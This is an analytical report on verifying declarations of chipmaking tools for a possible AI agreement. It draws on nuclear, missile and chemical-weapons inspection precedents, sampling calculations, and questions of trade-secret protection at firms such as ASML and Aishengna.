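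The American Enterprise Institute calculates that one ASML immersion machine could in theory expose wafers up to 2.4 million times a year. At that rate, those three machines could make up to 7.2 million exposures a year, enough for 180,000 finished wafers if each needed 40 passes, a figure invented for this example.

The buyers' declarations provide a different check. If every fab reports the tools it receives, the totals should match what toolmakers say they shipped. If a toolmaker declares 18 shipments but its customers report 17 arrivals, the missing machine could still be at sea, or someone could have diverted it. An honest fab that received one of the three hidden machines would also reveal it by reporting a serial number the toolmaker had never declared. The check fails if the buyer hides the machine too, as an undeclared fab would, but the lens count would still expose the difference.

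A mismatch does not prove cheating, because the lens supplier and the toolmaker may close their books on different dates, or a laboratory may have taken a lens for research. Light sources are harder to count than lenses because they contain parts that wear out, so their supplier would have to list complete units separately from spare parts. Nuclear inspectors face similar ambiguities, and the IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (1997) requires them to give a state the chance to explain an inconsistency before they draw a conclusion from it.

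These checks also depend on who owns the supplier. ASML buys its lenses and mirrors only from Zeiss, and the House committee quotes ASML's warning that it would "effectively cease to be able to conduct our business" without them. Zeiss's delivery records would therefore set a firm upper limit on estimates of how many machines ASML could build. Light-source delivery records would be a weaker check because ASML owns one of the makers, Cymer in California.

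The Chinese equivalent may be weaker still. The House committee lists an optics company called ZETOP among SiCarrier's subsidiaries, alongside Yuliangsheng. Nobody has confirmed that ZETOP makes the lenses for Aishengna's machines, but if it does, the lens count and the machine count could come from closely connected companies. Inspectors would then need to decide how much weight to give two sets of figures that might have the same source.

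An inspectorate would also need a starting count of machines in every country. The American Enterprise Institute estimates that Chinese fabs have several hundred immersion machines. Each fab would list its machines when the agreement began, and inspectors would compare the list with decades of delivery records from ASML, Nikon and the other makers. A machine missing from the first list could remain hidden for years, because the later totals would still add up without it.

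### The nuclear precedent

The closest existing precedent is the Additional Protocol, an agreement that states can sign with the IAEA to supplement their basic inspection agreements. It requires them to report on some of the equipment for making nuclear material as well as on the material itself. The IAEA's model text treats the manufacture of equipment quite differently from its export.

For manufacturing, Article 2.a.(iv) requires a state to describe "the scale of operations" at each place that carries out any of the 15 activities listed in Annex I, which range from assembling centrifuges to building shielded rooms for radioactive work. The state updates this description by 15 May each year. The IAEA's *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004) illustrates the level of detail with an imaginary country, Ruritania. Ruritania's centrifuge maker, Rotating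 Machines Inc., reports that it can make about 200 centrifuges a year and produced 20 during the period, without listing them individually.

Article 2.a.(ix) covers exports of equipment and certain materials listed in Annex II, and it requires much more detail. Every quarter, the exporting state reports what items it exported, how many, when, and where the buyer will use them. The guidelines add serial numbers and the manufacturer's address. Ruritania's sample entry identifies three lasers by serial number and names the foreign company that bought them. The IAEA can then ask the importing state whether the goods arrived, and that state has 60 days to answer. The form includes "not received" as a possible reply.

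An inspectorate for chipmaking tools could adopt the numbered entries, cross-references to earlier filings and explicit "nothing to declare" reports almost unchanged. The protocol also requires states to give the location and a general description of government-backed nuclear research, even when no nuclear material is present. A similar article for chipmaking would cover the Shenzhen EUV laboratory before it had a finished machine to declare.

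But the protocol's main equipment articles would work badly if negotiators copied them unchanged, because they require item-by-item reports only for exports. ASML exports nearly all of its machines, so the Netherlands would have to identify each of those by type, customer and date. Aishengna builds machines in Shanghai for Chinese fabs, so China would have to report only the plant's annual production capacity for lithography machines and a rough indication of how many it had made. Sales by Applied Materials to a fab in Arizona would escape detailed reporting for the same reason.

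Following the same rules would not give both governments equal assurance. China would receive a detailed record of Dutch sales to the rest of the world, while the other parties would receive an approximate total from Shanghai. An agreement on chipmaking tools would have to require the same information about domestic sales as about exports.

The protocol also has no equivalent of the stock equation for equipment, since states do not report how many centrifuges they had in storage at the start and end of the year. The IAEA instead compares manufacturing and trade reports with the rest of a country's declared nuclear programme and looks for inconsistencies. Its inspectors can examine production and shipping records at a manufacturing site to resolve a question, but the protocol forbids them from "mechanistically or systematically" verifying everything in a declaration.

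The precedent is also weaker for the United States and China because both are recognised nuclear-weapon states, and the IAEA's governing board let such states choose which of the model measures to accept. Under the version that the UK government (2024) published, Britain, also a nuclear-weapon state, reports on the manufacture of listed equipment only where the work is linked to nuclear fuel operations in a state without nuclear weapons. An equivalent clause for chipmaking tools could exempt most domestic production in the countries that the agreement was supposed to limit.

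### What Western toolmakers could file now

The five companies that answered the House committee could probably complete most of the declaration. They gave the committee their China sales figures for their 2022 to 2024 financial years and part of 2025, and identified their 30 largest customers there. In 2024 the five together earned $38 billion in China, or 39 percent of their worldwide revenue. Eight customers, including SMIC's Beijing operation, were among the top customers of all five companies, so an inspectorate could compare each of those buyers' filings with several suppliers' records.

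ASML's figures are the closest to a declaration because they include numbers of machines. China's share of its immersion sales rose from 26 percent in 2022 to 70 percent in 2024. The committee's percentages, applied to ASML's worldwide totals for 2024, imply that about 90 immersion machines and 157 dry ones went to China. Those 247 machines are 59 percent of all the lithography machines ASML sold that year, which matches the overall share the committee reports. The match shows only that the figures are consistent, since the committee used ASML's published totals to calculate its percentages. But the figures also show that ASML can sort its sales by machine type and destination.

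Revenue would be a poor substitute for these counts. China accounted for 59 percent of ASML's lithography machines in 2024 but only 36 percent of its sales revenue, because the EUV machines that went to other countries cost much more. An inspectorate that saw only financial accounts would have badly underestimated how many machines were arriving in China.

The committee's data also had inconsistencies that a common form would prevent. The companies' financial years ended at different times, and one company used calendar years instead. Applied Materials counted sales to restricted Chinese companies using a list from November 2024 and left out affiliates, while the others used a list from February 2025 and included affiliates, so the committee had to exclude Applied Materials from some combined figures. The committee also assumed that all the information the companies gave it was accurate,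 which an inspectorate could not do.

Licence records would be of limited help. One toolmaker applied for 196 US licences to supply SMIC or its restricted affiliates between January 2021 and December 2024. The government approved 110, refused 22 and returned 32 without a decision, and another 32 were still pending. But an approved licence does not prove that the company shipped anything, and a single application could cover several sites. The data the committee received did not specify the equipment. ASML and Tokyo Electron make most of their sales to China without a US licence, so the Dutch and Japanese governments would have to supply their own records.

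An existing US notification rule is a better starting point. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 740.26 License Exception Restricted Fabrication “Facility” (RFF)* lets exporters send certain less sensitive items to designated fabs on the Entity List without applying for individual licences. The exporter must notify the bureau 45 days before shipment, giving the fab's name and address, a description of the item, its price and the expected date. If the item is chipmaking equipment, the exporter must also report its installation within 30 days and confirm every year that the fab is not using it for advanced chips.

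Companies that use this exception already report much of what an international declaration would require, but they don't have to give serial numbers or report later resale and scrapping. The rule also excludes the most tightly controlled tools, which would matter most in an AI agreement. The House committee wants to require similar notifications from all exporters of chipmaking equipment, which would bring American practice much closer to a full declaration.

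### What Chinese toolmakers could file now

Naura and AMEC could probably adapt without much difficulty. Inspectors could use their published accounts to check whether the declared sales were plausible, but could not tell from revenue how many chambers a company sold or which fabs received them. Both companies would therefore have to open their internal delivery records, as Lam Research would.

Industry statistics would not fill the gap. The trade association SEMI put worldwide equipment sales at $117.1 billion in 2024, and the House committee calculated that the five foreign toolmakers accounted for $97.5 billion of this. The remaining $19.6 billion would have to cover all other companies, including Canon, Nikon and the Chinese toolmakers, and it is inexact because the two totals do not cover exactly the same months. The worldwide total also does not show whether Naura, AMEC or SiCarrier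 contributed figures, so inspectors could not use it to check any of them.

China's government may already have better information. The semiconductor association's figures on domestic purchases must come from fabs or toolmakers, and officials would presumably need purchase records to enforce the domestic-purchase rule for fabs that add capacity. If so, China could compile much of the buyers' side of a declaration from existing data.

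SiCarrier and Aishengna would have to make the biggest change, because they now say almost nothing publicly. A company that assembles lithography machines has to know which lens it put in each one and which fab has the machine, if only to carry out repairs. The obstacle is getting permission to disclose those records.

The paperwork would be light. If Aishengna builds about five machines in 2026, its individual entries would fit on a few pages, while ASML's would fill well over a hundred pages. But Aishengna would have to disclose the speed, overlay and customers of China's most advanced lithography machines, none of which it has made public. ASML already advertises its machines' performance and publishes its annual sales by type, so its rivals would learn much less from its declaration.

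## What inspectors would check at a tool factory

Inspectors would compare a toolmaker's declaration with things that are hard to change at short notice: machines on the factory floor, lenses in the storeroom, suppliers' delivery notes and tools running in customers' fabs. The rules for these checks would have to come mostly from arms control. The best model is the protocol to the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the missile agreement that Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent. Much of the protocol, whose text the Federation of American Scientists has published, would apply by analogy to a lithography plant.

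### One visit, from notice to report

Take the invented lithography company from the stock equation, which declared 20 machines built, 18 shipped and five left in stock.

Inspectors under the INF Treaty named the site they wanted to see after arriving at the airport, and their hosts then had nine hours to get them there. Nine hours is probably too short for staff at a lithography plant to dismantle and hide a half-built machine. But naming the site late adds little surprise when a country has only one or two such plants, so the inspectorate would have to make its inspection dates unpredictable instead.

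When inspectors arrived, the company would give them a diagram showing where every declared machine was, as hosts did for missiles under the INF Treaty. The two sides would have agreed on the site's boundary beforehand. Aishengna shares an address with Yuliangsheng, so a boundary around only one company's floors would let the other store machines next door, outside the inspected area. Baker proposes that inspectors at fabs check the building against its declared design to find secret rooms, and they could do the same at tool factories.

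Inspectors would then watch the exits. INF inspection teams could post people at the gates and at the doors of large buildings, and no vehicle big enough to carry a missile could leave until they had inspected it. Without a similar rule at a tool factory, staff could move a machine out of one hall while inspectors counted the machines in the next.

Of the five remaining machines, two might be in the warehouse and three on the test floor with their lenses already installed. Inspectors would count these and then look for any undeclared ones. Under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991, inspectors could confirm the declared items and also "the absence of any other item of inspection", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Procedures for the Inspection of Covered Objects, Containers, Launch Canisters, Vehicles*. The INF Treaty let inspectors look inside a room, crate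 or vehicle only if it was big enough to hold a covered item. For lithography, the minimum size could be that of a projection lens in its packing.

Besides counting the five machines, inspectors would read the serial numbers on each frame and lens to check that these are the five that were declared. A company could swap the nameplate on a frame fairly easily, but the lens number would be harder to fake if the lens supplier had declared it separately.

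Inspectors would next check the parts store. In the earlier example, 23 lenses went into new machines, but the company declared only 20 machines. Inspectors would count the unused lenses themselves, check deliveries against the supplier's own records, and ask to see any lens the company claimed had broken. To hide the three extra machines, the company would need either false delivery records or three broken lenses that convinced the inspectors.

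Inspectors would pick some of the 18 declared shipments and ask for the haulier's invoice, any customs papers, and the installation engineers' travel records. Then they would pick invoices and engineers' trips from the company's accounts and ask which declared machine each one was for. Only the second check could expose a machine missing from the declaration, because it starts from records that a secret delivery would also create.

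The inspectorate would finish by visiting customers, using a method Baker describes for AI chips. Inspectors choose identification numbers at random, and the site's operator shows them the matching items. The operator might claim that a chosen chip had just left, so Baker suggests a minimum time between receiving chips and sending them on. Requiring notice before each departure would be simpler for lithography machines. Inspectors could then easily check a claim that machine A-147 was in transit.

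An INF team had 24 hours for most inspections, plus up to eight more if the hosts agreed, and then four hours to write its report on site. Someone from each side signed the measurements. If a question remained, the hosts photographed the object or building and the team attached the photo to its report. Inspecting a tool factory would take longer because of the records. Baker cites an IAEA publication saying a full inventory at a large nuclear site can take up to ten inspectors one to two weeks. A lithography plant has far fewer items to count, so a few days would probably be enough.

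### The same visit at an etching-tool maker

At a company such as AMEC or Lam Research, inspectors would count process chambers instead of complete machines. This changes almost every step.

Nine hours' notice would be too long if the company wanted to hide something, because a lorry could take several chambers away in that time. The size limit would also be less useful, because a crate large enough for a chamber could hold a pump or a power supply instead, and inspectors would have to open much more of the warehouse. They would also need to see inside chambers under assembly, at least well enough to tell an etching chamber from a deposition chamber.

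Checking parts deliveries would be less precise for etching tools because an etching chamber has no equivalent of the projection lens. The closest part may be the radio-frequency power supply that turns the gas inside into plasma. But some chambers need more than one, and fabs buy replacements for failed units. Inspectors could therefore use the supplier's deliveries only to set an upper limit on the number of chambers.

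Random sampling works well for chambers because hiding three etching chambers would hardly change a country's chip output, though hiding three lithography machines could matter. A cheat would need to hide dozens or hundreds of chambers, and random checks detect that many missing items quickly. If 100 of 2,000 declared chambers were missing from their stated locations, 45 random checks would have a 90 percent chance of finding at least one missing.

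### Gate monitoring at Votkinsk and Magna

Inspectors on a visit see only what is in a factory that day. The INF Treaty supplemented visits with portal monitoring, which ran day and night at one plant in each country. Each side could station up to 30 inspectors outside the other's plant for up to 13 years. They could patrol the fence and check what came out, but could not go inside.

The United States chose this measure because a banned missile and a permitted one were hard to tell apart at Votkinsk, a closed city in the Urals. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter from an official US history, the plant there had assembled the banned SS-20 and was still assembling the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. The two had similar first stages and left in similar canisters on similar railcars. Their second stages differed in length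 by only 20 centimetres.

The United States had no such overlap in its production, but it opened a plant at Magna, Utah, to inspectors for the sake of reciprocity. The plant had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II missile until 1987.

Monitoring began at both sites in July 1988. At Votkinsk, each shift had a duty officer and three inspectors, and two-person teams also walked the 4.7-kilometre perimeter, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk*. Within a few months, 23 of the Americans were contractors, including engineers, linguists and chefs. The Americans installed traffic lights, gates, cameras and infrared devices that measured passing vehicles. Inspectors could open eight missile canisters a year, which made it risky to hide an SS-20 in an SS-25 canister.

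The Soviet inspectors at Magna used simpler equipment. About 400 to 500 vehicles passed through the plant's gates each week, according to a later part of the Federation of American Scientists' history. When one carried something large enough to be a Pershing II first stage, the inspectors measured it with a tape and a fixed rod.

The worst dispute was over CargoScan, an X-ray machine that the Americans wanted to use to measure missiles inside closed railcars. The Americans declared it ready in January 1990, a year and a half after monitoring began. Soviet officials objected to its safety procedures and to the storage of its images on magnetic tape. On 1 March they refused to let the Americans scan a railcar, which sat under American observation for more than a week. On 9 March the Soviets moved it out unscanned and sent two more railcars after it. The American inspectors measured the cars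 by hand and looked inside one canister.

Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister. Experts from both countries then spent five days at the plant and agreed on changes to the procedure, and CargoScan was working by the end of the month, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The delay had already helped the treaty's opponents in Washington argue that nobody could verify such agreements, according to The Moscow Times (2015). *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in Arms Control* (2019), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), concludes that settling such disputes successfully often depends more on politics than on technology. The CargoScan settlement fits this conclusion because both governments wanted the treaty to survive.

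INF met its own goal, as the two countries destroyed all the missiles they had declared, 1,846 Soviet and 846 American, according to the On-Site Inspection Agency's *INF Treaty On-Site Inspections* (1994). Baker counts INF's verification system among those with no known major failure. Portal monitoring ended on schedule on 31 May 2001. The treaty lapsed in August 2019 after the United States accused Russia of violating it and withdrew, as the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019) describes. The inspectors had been gone for 18 years by then, so the violation is not evidence that portal monitoring failed.

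START also gave both sides a right to monitor factories, but only the Americans used it. They stayed at Votkinsk after 2001, while Russia never set up a site in the United States, according to the Arms Control Association's *Officials Mark End of INF Treaty Inspections* (2001). Russia's right then expired because the United States had stopped making the missile it covered. START dropped the X-rays. Inspectors instead measured canisters, looked inside them, and recorded a unique number on each missile, according to the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency's fact sheet *Continuous Portal Monitoring under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START)*.

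START's method looks better than INF's for lithography plants. Toolmakers would object strongly to X-rays of their machines, and inspectors would have little need for X-rays if they could read a serial number on each lens as it left. A lithography machine ships in many crates, so the agreement should require the company to announce each lens crate before it reaches the gate. Inspectors could open a few of the other crates each year to check that they did not contain lenses. The two sides should also test any inspection equipment before the agreement takes effect, to avoid repeating the problems with CargoScan.

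Permanent monitoring of an etching-tool plant would probably not be worth the trouble, because inspectors would have to examine a constant flow of chambers and spare parts, and a company could do the final assembly elsewhere.

### How chemical inspectors choose plants

The INF Treaty also allowed each side the same number of short-notice visits to formerly declared sites, starting at 20 a year for the first three years, then 15, and finally ten. By June 1994 each side had made 105 visits. Equal quotas suit two countries with a limited number of missile sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention had to cover thousands of commercial plants in many countries, so under its verification annex plants are selected for inspection based on risk and at random.

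The convention puts chemicals into schedules according to how dangerous they are and how widely industry uses them. Schedule 2 chemicals could serve as weapons or ingredients for them but have limited commercial uses. The inspectorate visits plants that handle significant amounts of these chemicals, more often where the risk is higher. It gives at least 48 hours' notice and can stay for up to 96 hours. Schedule 3 chemicals are those that industry uses in large quantities. The inspectorate chooses at random among the plants that make them and many other chemical plants, with weights for factors such as geographical balance. It gives these plants 120 hours' notice and normally stays no more than 24 hours.

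When the team arrives, plant staff have up to three hours to brief it on the site, its activities and its safety rules. The team then tours the relevant areas and compares the equipment and records with the declaration. It may take samples to check for chemicals that should not be there. Within 24 hours of finishing the inspection, it reviews its preliminary findings with the state's representatives, who can later comment on the draft report.

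Under an agreement on chipmaking tools, inspectors could choose some sites by risk and others at random. Lithography plants would carry the highest risk, and each country has so few that inspectors could visit all of them every year. Customers' fabs are more numerous, so inspectors could visit a random sample.

But the convention's limits on visits would be too low. For Schedule 3 plants and the other chemical plants combined, a state need not accept more visits a year than three plus 5 percent of its declared sites, or 20, whichever is lower. Suppose China declared 60 fabs, which would allow six visits a year, and Aishengna had sold two machines to each of ten fabs. A random sample of 14 of those 20 machines would usually cover nine or ten fabs, so inspectors would run out of visits before they had checked the whole sample.

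### How many machines to check

Baker gives a formula for the number of random checks needed to catch a violation:

**n = log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − M/N)**

Here *N* is the number of declared items, *M* is the number that must be missing for the violation to be serious, *p* is the desired chance of detection, and *n* is the number of checks. Baker also multiplies the result by the number of times a year inspectors need to repeat the exercise.

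The formula is based on the chance of finding nothing missing. If 5 of 130 machines are missing, a random check has a 125 in 130 chance of landing on a machine that is present. The chance that *n* checks all do so is (125/130)ⁿ. This falls below 10 percent at 59 checks, so 59 checks give a 90 percent chance of detecting a missing machine.

This calculation assumes that inspectors could pick the same machine twice (sampling with replacement). In practice they would cross each machine off the list after checking it, so each further check would be more likely to find a gap. Baker notes that the formula is therefore slightly cautious. That is true for large numbers of chips, but for small numbers of lithography machines the formula is considerably more cautious.

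Without replacement, inspectors miss the violation only if all five missing machines are among those they leave unchecked. After 48 checks, 82 machines remain, and the chance of this is:

(82 × 81 × 80 × 79 × 78) ÷ (130 × 129 × 128 × 127 × 126) = 9.5 percent

So 48 checks give slightly more than a 90 percent chance of detection, and 47 give slightly less. If 2 machines out of 20 are missing, inspectors need 14 checks to exceed 90 percent. That leaves six machines unchecked, and the chance that both missing ones are among them is (6 × 5) ÷ (20 × 19), or 7.9 percent.

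| Declared machines | Missing | Baker's formula | Without replacement | Share checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 5 | 59 | 48 | 37 percent |
| 20 | 2 | 22 | 14 | 70 percent |

In the smaller case, Baker's formula gives 22 checks for 20 machines, so it does not suit a company the size of Aishengna. With so few machines, inspectors might as well check them all.

The results depend heavily on how many missing machines count as serious. If the limit were five for every company, inspectors would need to check only 7 of Aishengna's 20 machines, but there would be a good chance that nobody noticed if the company lost track of one or two. A limit based on the number of wafers the missing machines could process would be fairer than one based on a percentage of each company's output. Inspectors would need to know the speed of Aishengna's machines to set this limit, which is another reason to include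 speed in the declaration.

A company that evades detection one year has to evade it again the next. If five machines stayed missing and inspectors drew a fresh sample of 48 each year, the chance of evading detection both times would be less than 1 percent.

### Tools that nobody declared

Sampling declared tools cannot reveal undeclared ones. To find the three hidden machines in the earlier example, inspectors would need intelligence, supplier records or an inspection of an unlisted site.

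Nuclear inspectors have depended heavily on intelligence agencies. Baker counts four countries in which the IAEA investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, the IAEA began investigating mainly because of tips from intelligence agencies. In Iraq, it had special powers from the UN Security Council after the Gulf War. Almost all of these cases involved states without the Additional Protocol in force, so the IAEA had fewer ways to find the sites itself.

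Intelligence agencies might find secret chipmaking tool production harder to detect than a secret nuclear program. Baker points out that enriching uranium scatters particles that inspectors can detect, while AI has no obvious equivalent. A lithography plant is also easier to mistake for ordinary industry than a reactor is. But a secret toolmaker needs lenses, light sources, engineers and a fab to sell to, and any of these could reveal it. Former employees could also expose it, if the agreement protected people who reported violations.

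A challenge inspection, which one party demands at a suspected site, declared or not, could confirm such a suspicion. Governments have been reluctant to use this power. Under the IAEA's older agreements, inspectors could request a special inspection, but in practice they first needed credible evidence of a violation. Baker notes that they did not conduct one even after Israel bombed a building in Syria that news reports described as a possible reactor.

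In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari drew on a database covering 33 arms control treaties. They write that formal challenge inspections go unused when a great power backs the violator. They propose starting AI inspections automatically when computing data looks abnormal, so that no government has to make an accusation.

If a toolmaker could not explain a gap between the lenses it received and the machines it declared within, say, 60 days, inspectors could visit any site connected with the lenses. This would probably work better against a company with an independent supplier than against one whose supplier helped it hide lenses. China and the United States would therefore still need the right to demand inspections based on intelligence, perhaps with a small yearly quota to discourage them from using inspections to collect secrets.

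### The workload on each side

ASML's sales figures give a rough idea of how much work its machines would create. ASML (2026) reported selling 300 new and 27 used lithography machines in 2025, down from 380 and 38 the year before. The 2025 total included 48 EUV machines, according to MarketBeat. If immersion sales stayed at their 2024 level of 129 machines, about 177 machines would have needed individual entries. The true number is probably somewhat higher, because ASML attributes much of its 2025 growth to EUV and immersion machines in its annual report.

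If 5 of 177 machines did not match the declaration, inspectors would have to check 65 to have a 90 percent chance of finding at least one of the 5. If they could check three machines on each trip to a fab, they would need 22 trips. A team of four spending three days on each trip, including travel, would work 264 person-days a year, little more than one full-time job. Inspectors should be able to read a serial number without the fab stopping the machine.

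The number of checks would grow with sales. ASML sold 17 EUV and 45 immersion machines in the third quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). A full year at that rate would mean 248 machines and 91 checks. *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that ASML had planned to increase its capacity by 30 percent in 2027 and possibly by another 30 percent in 2028. Both increases would raise the number of checks to around 155 a year.

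Most of these visits would take place outside the Netherlands. Taiwan and South Korea accounted for 63 percent of ASML's equipment sales by value in the third quarter, China for 23 percent and the United States for 13 percent. South Korea would have to join the agreement, and Taipei and Beijing would both have to accept the arrangements for inspecting fabs in Taiwan.

Aishengna's own sales would create much less work for inspectors. They could check all five machines it reportedly planned for 2026 and would need 14 checks for the 20 planned for 2027.

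But Chinese fabs would also have to account for the immersion machines they already have, estimated at several hundred and nearly all from foreign makers. If they had 600, inspectors would need to check 221 to have a 90 percent chance of noticing that five were missing. Many of the machines are in the same buildings, so inspectors would need fewer than 221 trips. Even so, inspectors in China would spend far more time on ASML's machines than on Aishengna's.

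Permanent gate monitoring would need many more people. At the INF Treaty's staffing levels, monitoring one gate at ASML and one at Aishengna would take up to 60 inspectors, or 30 per gate. The Chemical Weapons Convention has about 100 inspectors in total, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. If five machines left Aishengna in a year, its gate would have up to six inspectors per machine. A few staff with cameras and advance notice of each shipment could probably monitor the gate, with a larger team only if production rose or the numbers stopped matching.

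Etching tools are harder to plan for, because the inspectorate could not decide how many inspectors to hire until it had the makers' first declarations of chambers.

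## Protecting trade secrets on both sides

Declarations and inspections could expose how a toolmaker's machines work, who supplies their parts, and what its customers are building, and each disclosure would hurt a different company most.

ASML has the most to lose if a rival learns how its machines work. It told Reuters that it needed nearly two decades and billions of euros to get from a working EUV prototype to the first commercial chips (*Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power*, 2025). Aishengna has less that others would want to copy, but it could lose sales if its machines' performance became known. For example, its declaration might give a speed of 100 wafers an hour (an invented figure), against 330 for ASML's best immersion machine. Chinese fabs might then delay their orders, and ASML would know how little it had to cut its prices to win them back. This concern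 is an inference, because Aishengna, SMEE and Yuliangsheng did not respond to Reuters' requests for comment in 2026.

Supplier names are more sensitive in China than in the West. ASML's dependence on Zeiss is widely known in the industry. But people familiar with the Shenzhen EUV project told Reuters that it uses export-restricted parts from Nikon and Canon, and that intermediary companies sometimes hide the final buyer. Canon said it was not aware of this, and Nikon declined to comment. A foreign government that obtained the project's supplier list could use it to cut off the parts.

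Chipmakers keep what they are building secret, and toolmakers can also profit from those secrets. In April 2026, a Taiwanese court sentenced a former TSMC engineer to ten years in prison for passing secrets about 2-nanometre chips to his new employer, Tokyo Electron, according to IO+'s *Industrial espionage* (2026). Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese subsidiary had to pay about $4.8 million. Chinese chipmakers such as SMIC would probably lose most if their plans were disclosed, because foreign governments as well as competitors want the information.

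### Theft and recruitment at ASML

The best-documented theft from ASML involved XTAL, a Californian start-up founded by a former ASML engineer, Zongchang Yu. In November 2018 a jury found that XTAL had stolen trade secrets and had acted maliciously on every count. The court's final judgment was for $845 million, which ASML (2019) said it could not collect because XTAL was bankrupt.

The evidence of theft is strong. According to an article about the trial on the website of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, one engineer had copied all two million lines of source code for ASML software that corrects the patterns a lithography machine prints. XTAL's lawyer admitted this but said XTAL never used the code. Two former ASML employees later pleaded guilty to taking computer data. ASML said it had spent ten years and $100 million on software that XTAL replicated in two years.

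The Chinese government's role is less certain. ASML's lead lawyer told the court that the theft was "a plot to get technology for the Chinese government", and that XTAL and a Beijing company, Dongfang, were essentially the same business. But a few months later ASML publicly denied being a victim of Chinese espionage. It said that employees of several nationalities had stolen the software to enrich themselves, with funding from South Korea and China, and meant to sell a competing product to a South Korean customer. ASML's lawyers had a reason to emphasise a Chinese plot, while its executives had a reason to play one down because they wanted to keep selling to China. The verdict didn't settle the matter, because the judge had told ASML to focus on XTAL, the American company. Yu left for China before the police could arrest him, and he now runs Dongfang with government support.

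There is less public evidence about a later case. ASML disclosed in its annual report that a former employee in China had taken data about its technology, according to the BBC's *US-China chip war*. ASML said the incident might have violated export controls but was not material to its business. In a separate case, a Dutch court sentenced a Russian former ASML employee in July 2025 to three years in prison for passing technology to Russia, as AFP reported in *Dutch court jails 'chip spy' Russian for three years* (2025). The court acquitted him of taking payment for it, according to Associated Press (2025).

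China has also hired people who know ASML's technology. Reuters found government documents showing that a recruitment drive that began in 2019 offered chip experts working abroad signing bonuses starting at 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000). Patent filings show that a team under Lin Nan, ASML's former head of light source technology, applied for eight EUV patents in 18 months. The claim that former ASML engineers built the Shenzhen prototype depends on two unnamed people. One of them said a recruit received an identity card in a false name, and another person independently confirmed that the project used such cards. Hiring a former employee is not in itself theft, and Reuters could not determine whether anyone had taken legal action against those involved.

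Inspections played no part in any of these cases. The thieves took software and documents, and the recruits brought years of experience. An inspector reading serial numbers could get none of this. Chinese companies can also study ASML's immersion machines in China. More than 300 of ASML's DUV machines are thought to be running in Chinese fabs, and critics of the MATCH Act warn that chipmakers could take them apart and copy them, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Covering up a finished immersion machine in the Netherlands would therefore protect fairly little. EUV machines need much stricter protection, because ASML has never sold one to a customer in China.

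### What shipment records reveal

A competitor could use shipment records the same way a verifier could. In the earlier invented example, ten lithography machines were enough for 350,000 finished wafers a year. If TSMC ordered ten for a new building, Samsung could do the same calculation and learn the maximum output TSMC planned there, perhaps months before the building opened.

The Dutch government already withholds some of this information. In January 2025 its foreign ministry confirmed to Reuters that since September 2023 it had left most of ASML's sales to China out of its public figures on sensitive exports. The ministry said it had to disclose licences for goods on the European Union's list, such as EUV machines, but not for the DUV machines on a newer Dutch list. China ranked sixth among destinations in the published figures for 2023, with €253 million of sensitive exports. Reuters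 calculated that China would have ranked first if the figures had included ASML's DUV sales.

The ministry's reason was that anyone could easily trace the figures back to specific companies. Any agreement would face the same difficulty. Statisticians usually protect companies by publishing only totals, but a total for Dutch lithography exports is ASML's figure, and a total for Chinese immersion production would be Aishengna's. Secrecy did not protect ASML for long, because later in 2025 the House committee published China's share of the company's immersion sales.

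Secrecy can also harm the company it protects. In 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told ASML's leaders he was concerned that EUV machines might have reached China, according to a Reuters story on Euronext's website. ASML denied that any had. DutchNews.nl (2026) reported that the United States had raised such suspicions before without producing evidence, which left ASML having to prove that no machines had reached China. If inspectors had regularly confirmed the location of every EUV machine, ASML could have answered with the inspection records.

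### Protections during a visit

Managed access is inspection under agreed limits that protect secrets unrelated to compliance. The most detailed model is the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) rules for challenge inspections, set out in the *Annex on Implementation and Verification* (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site). A state may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers, and ask inspectors to choose only some of the buildings to inspect. If it gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the inspectors' concern in another way. No state had requested a challenge inspection by 2021, so the rules had not yet been tested in a real one.

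At a lithography plant, staff could cover the wafer stage, light source and control screens, and leave the frame and lens housing visible. This would hide most of what a rival could learn by looking. But inspectors could no longer confirm what the machine can do, so a company could declare a fast new model as a slow old one. To deter this, the rules could let inspectors choose one covered machine on each visit and have a single inspector look under the covers.

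**Serial-number-only checks.** The company could go further and cover everything except a small opening over each serial number. Inspectors could then confirm that machine A-147 and lens L-163 were present, but not that A-147 was an immersion machine. This would not be enough for a new model, but it would be for a machine that inspectors had already examined fully, as long as the lens supplier had declared the lens number separately.

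**Weighing and sealing crates.** Inspectors could check each crate's weight against the declaration at the gate, then attach a numbered seal that breaks if anyone opens the crate. Inspectors at the customer's fab would check the seal. Nobody would see the contents in transit, which would also protect the company from spies among those handling the shipment. But an EUV machine weighs about 180 tons, so a 1 percent error across all its crates would be 1.8 tons, enough to conceal a substantial component. The company could also add ballast to match the declared weight. A seal shows only that the contents have not changed since it was applied, so an inspector would have to watch the packing of some crates.

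Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, every member state receives the names, nationalities and ranks of proposed inspectors and can refuse individuals. The Netherlands could use a similar right to keep out anyone who had worked for Huawei, and China could refuse anyone from ASML. Such refusals would protect secrets from the people best able to understand them, but those people are also best able to detect cheating. If both governments refused everyone with experience in lithography, the remaining inspectors might not be able to tell whether a supposedly broken lens was really broken. It would help to limit the number of refusals, recruit optics specialists from countries without a toolmaker, and bar inspectors from working for a toolmaker for several years after they leave.

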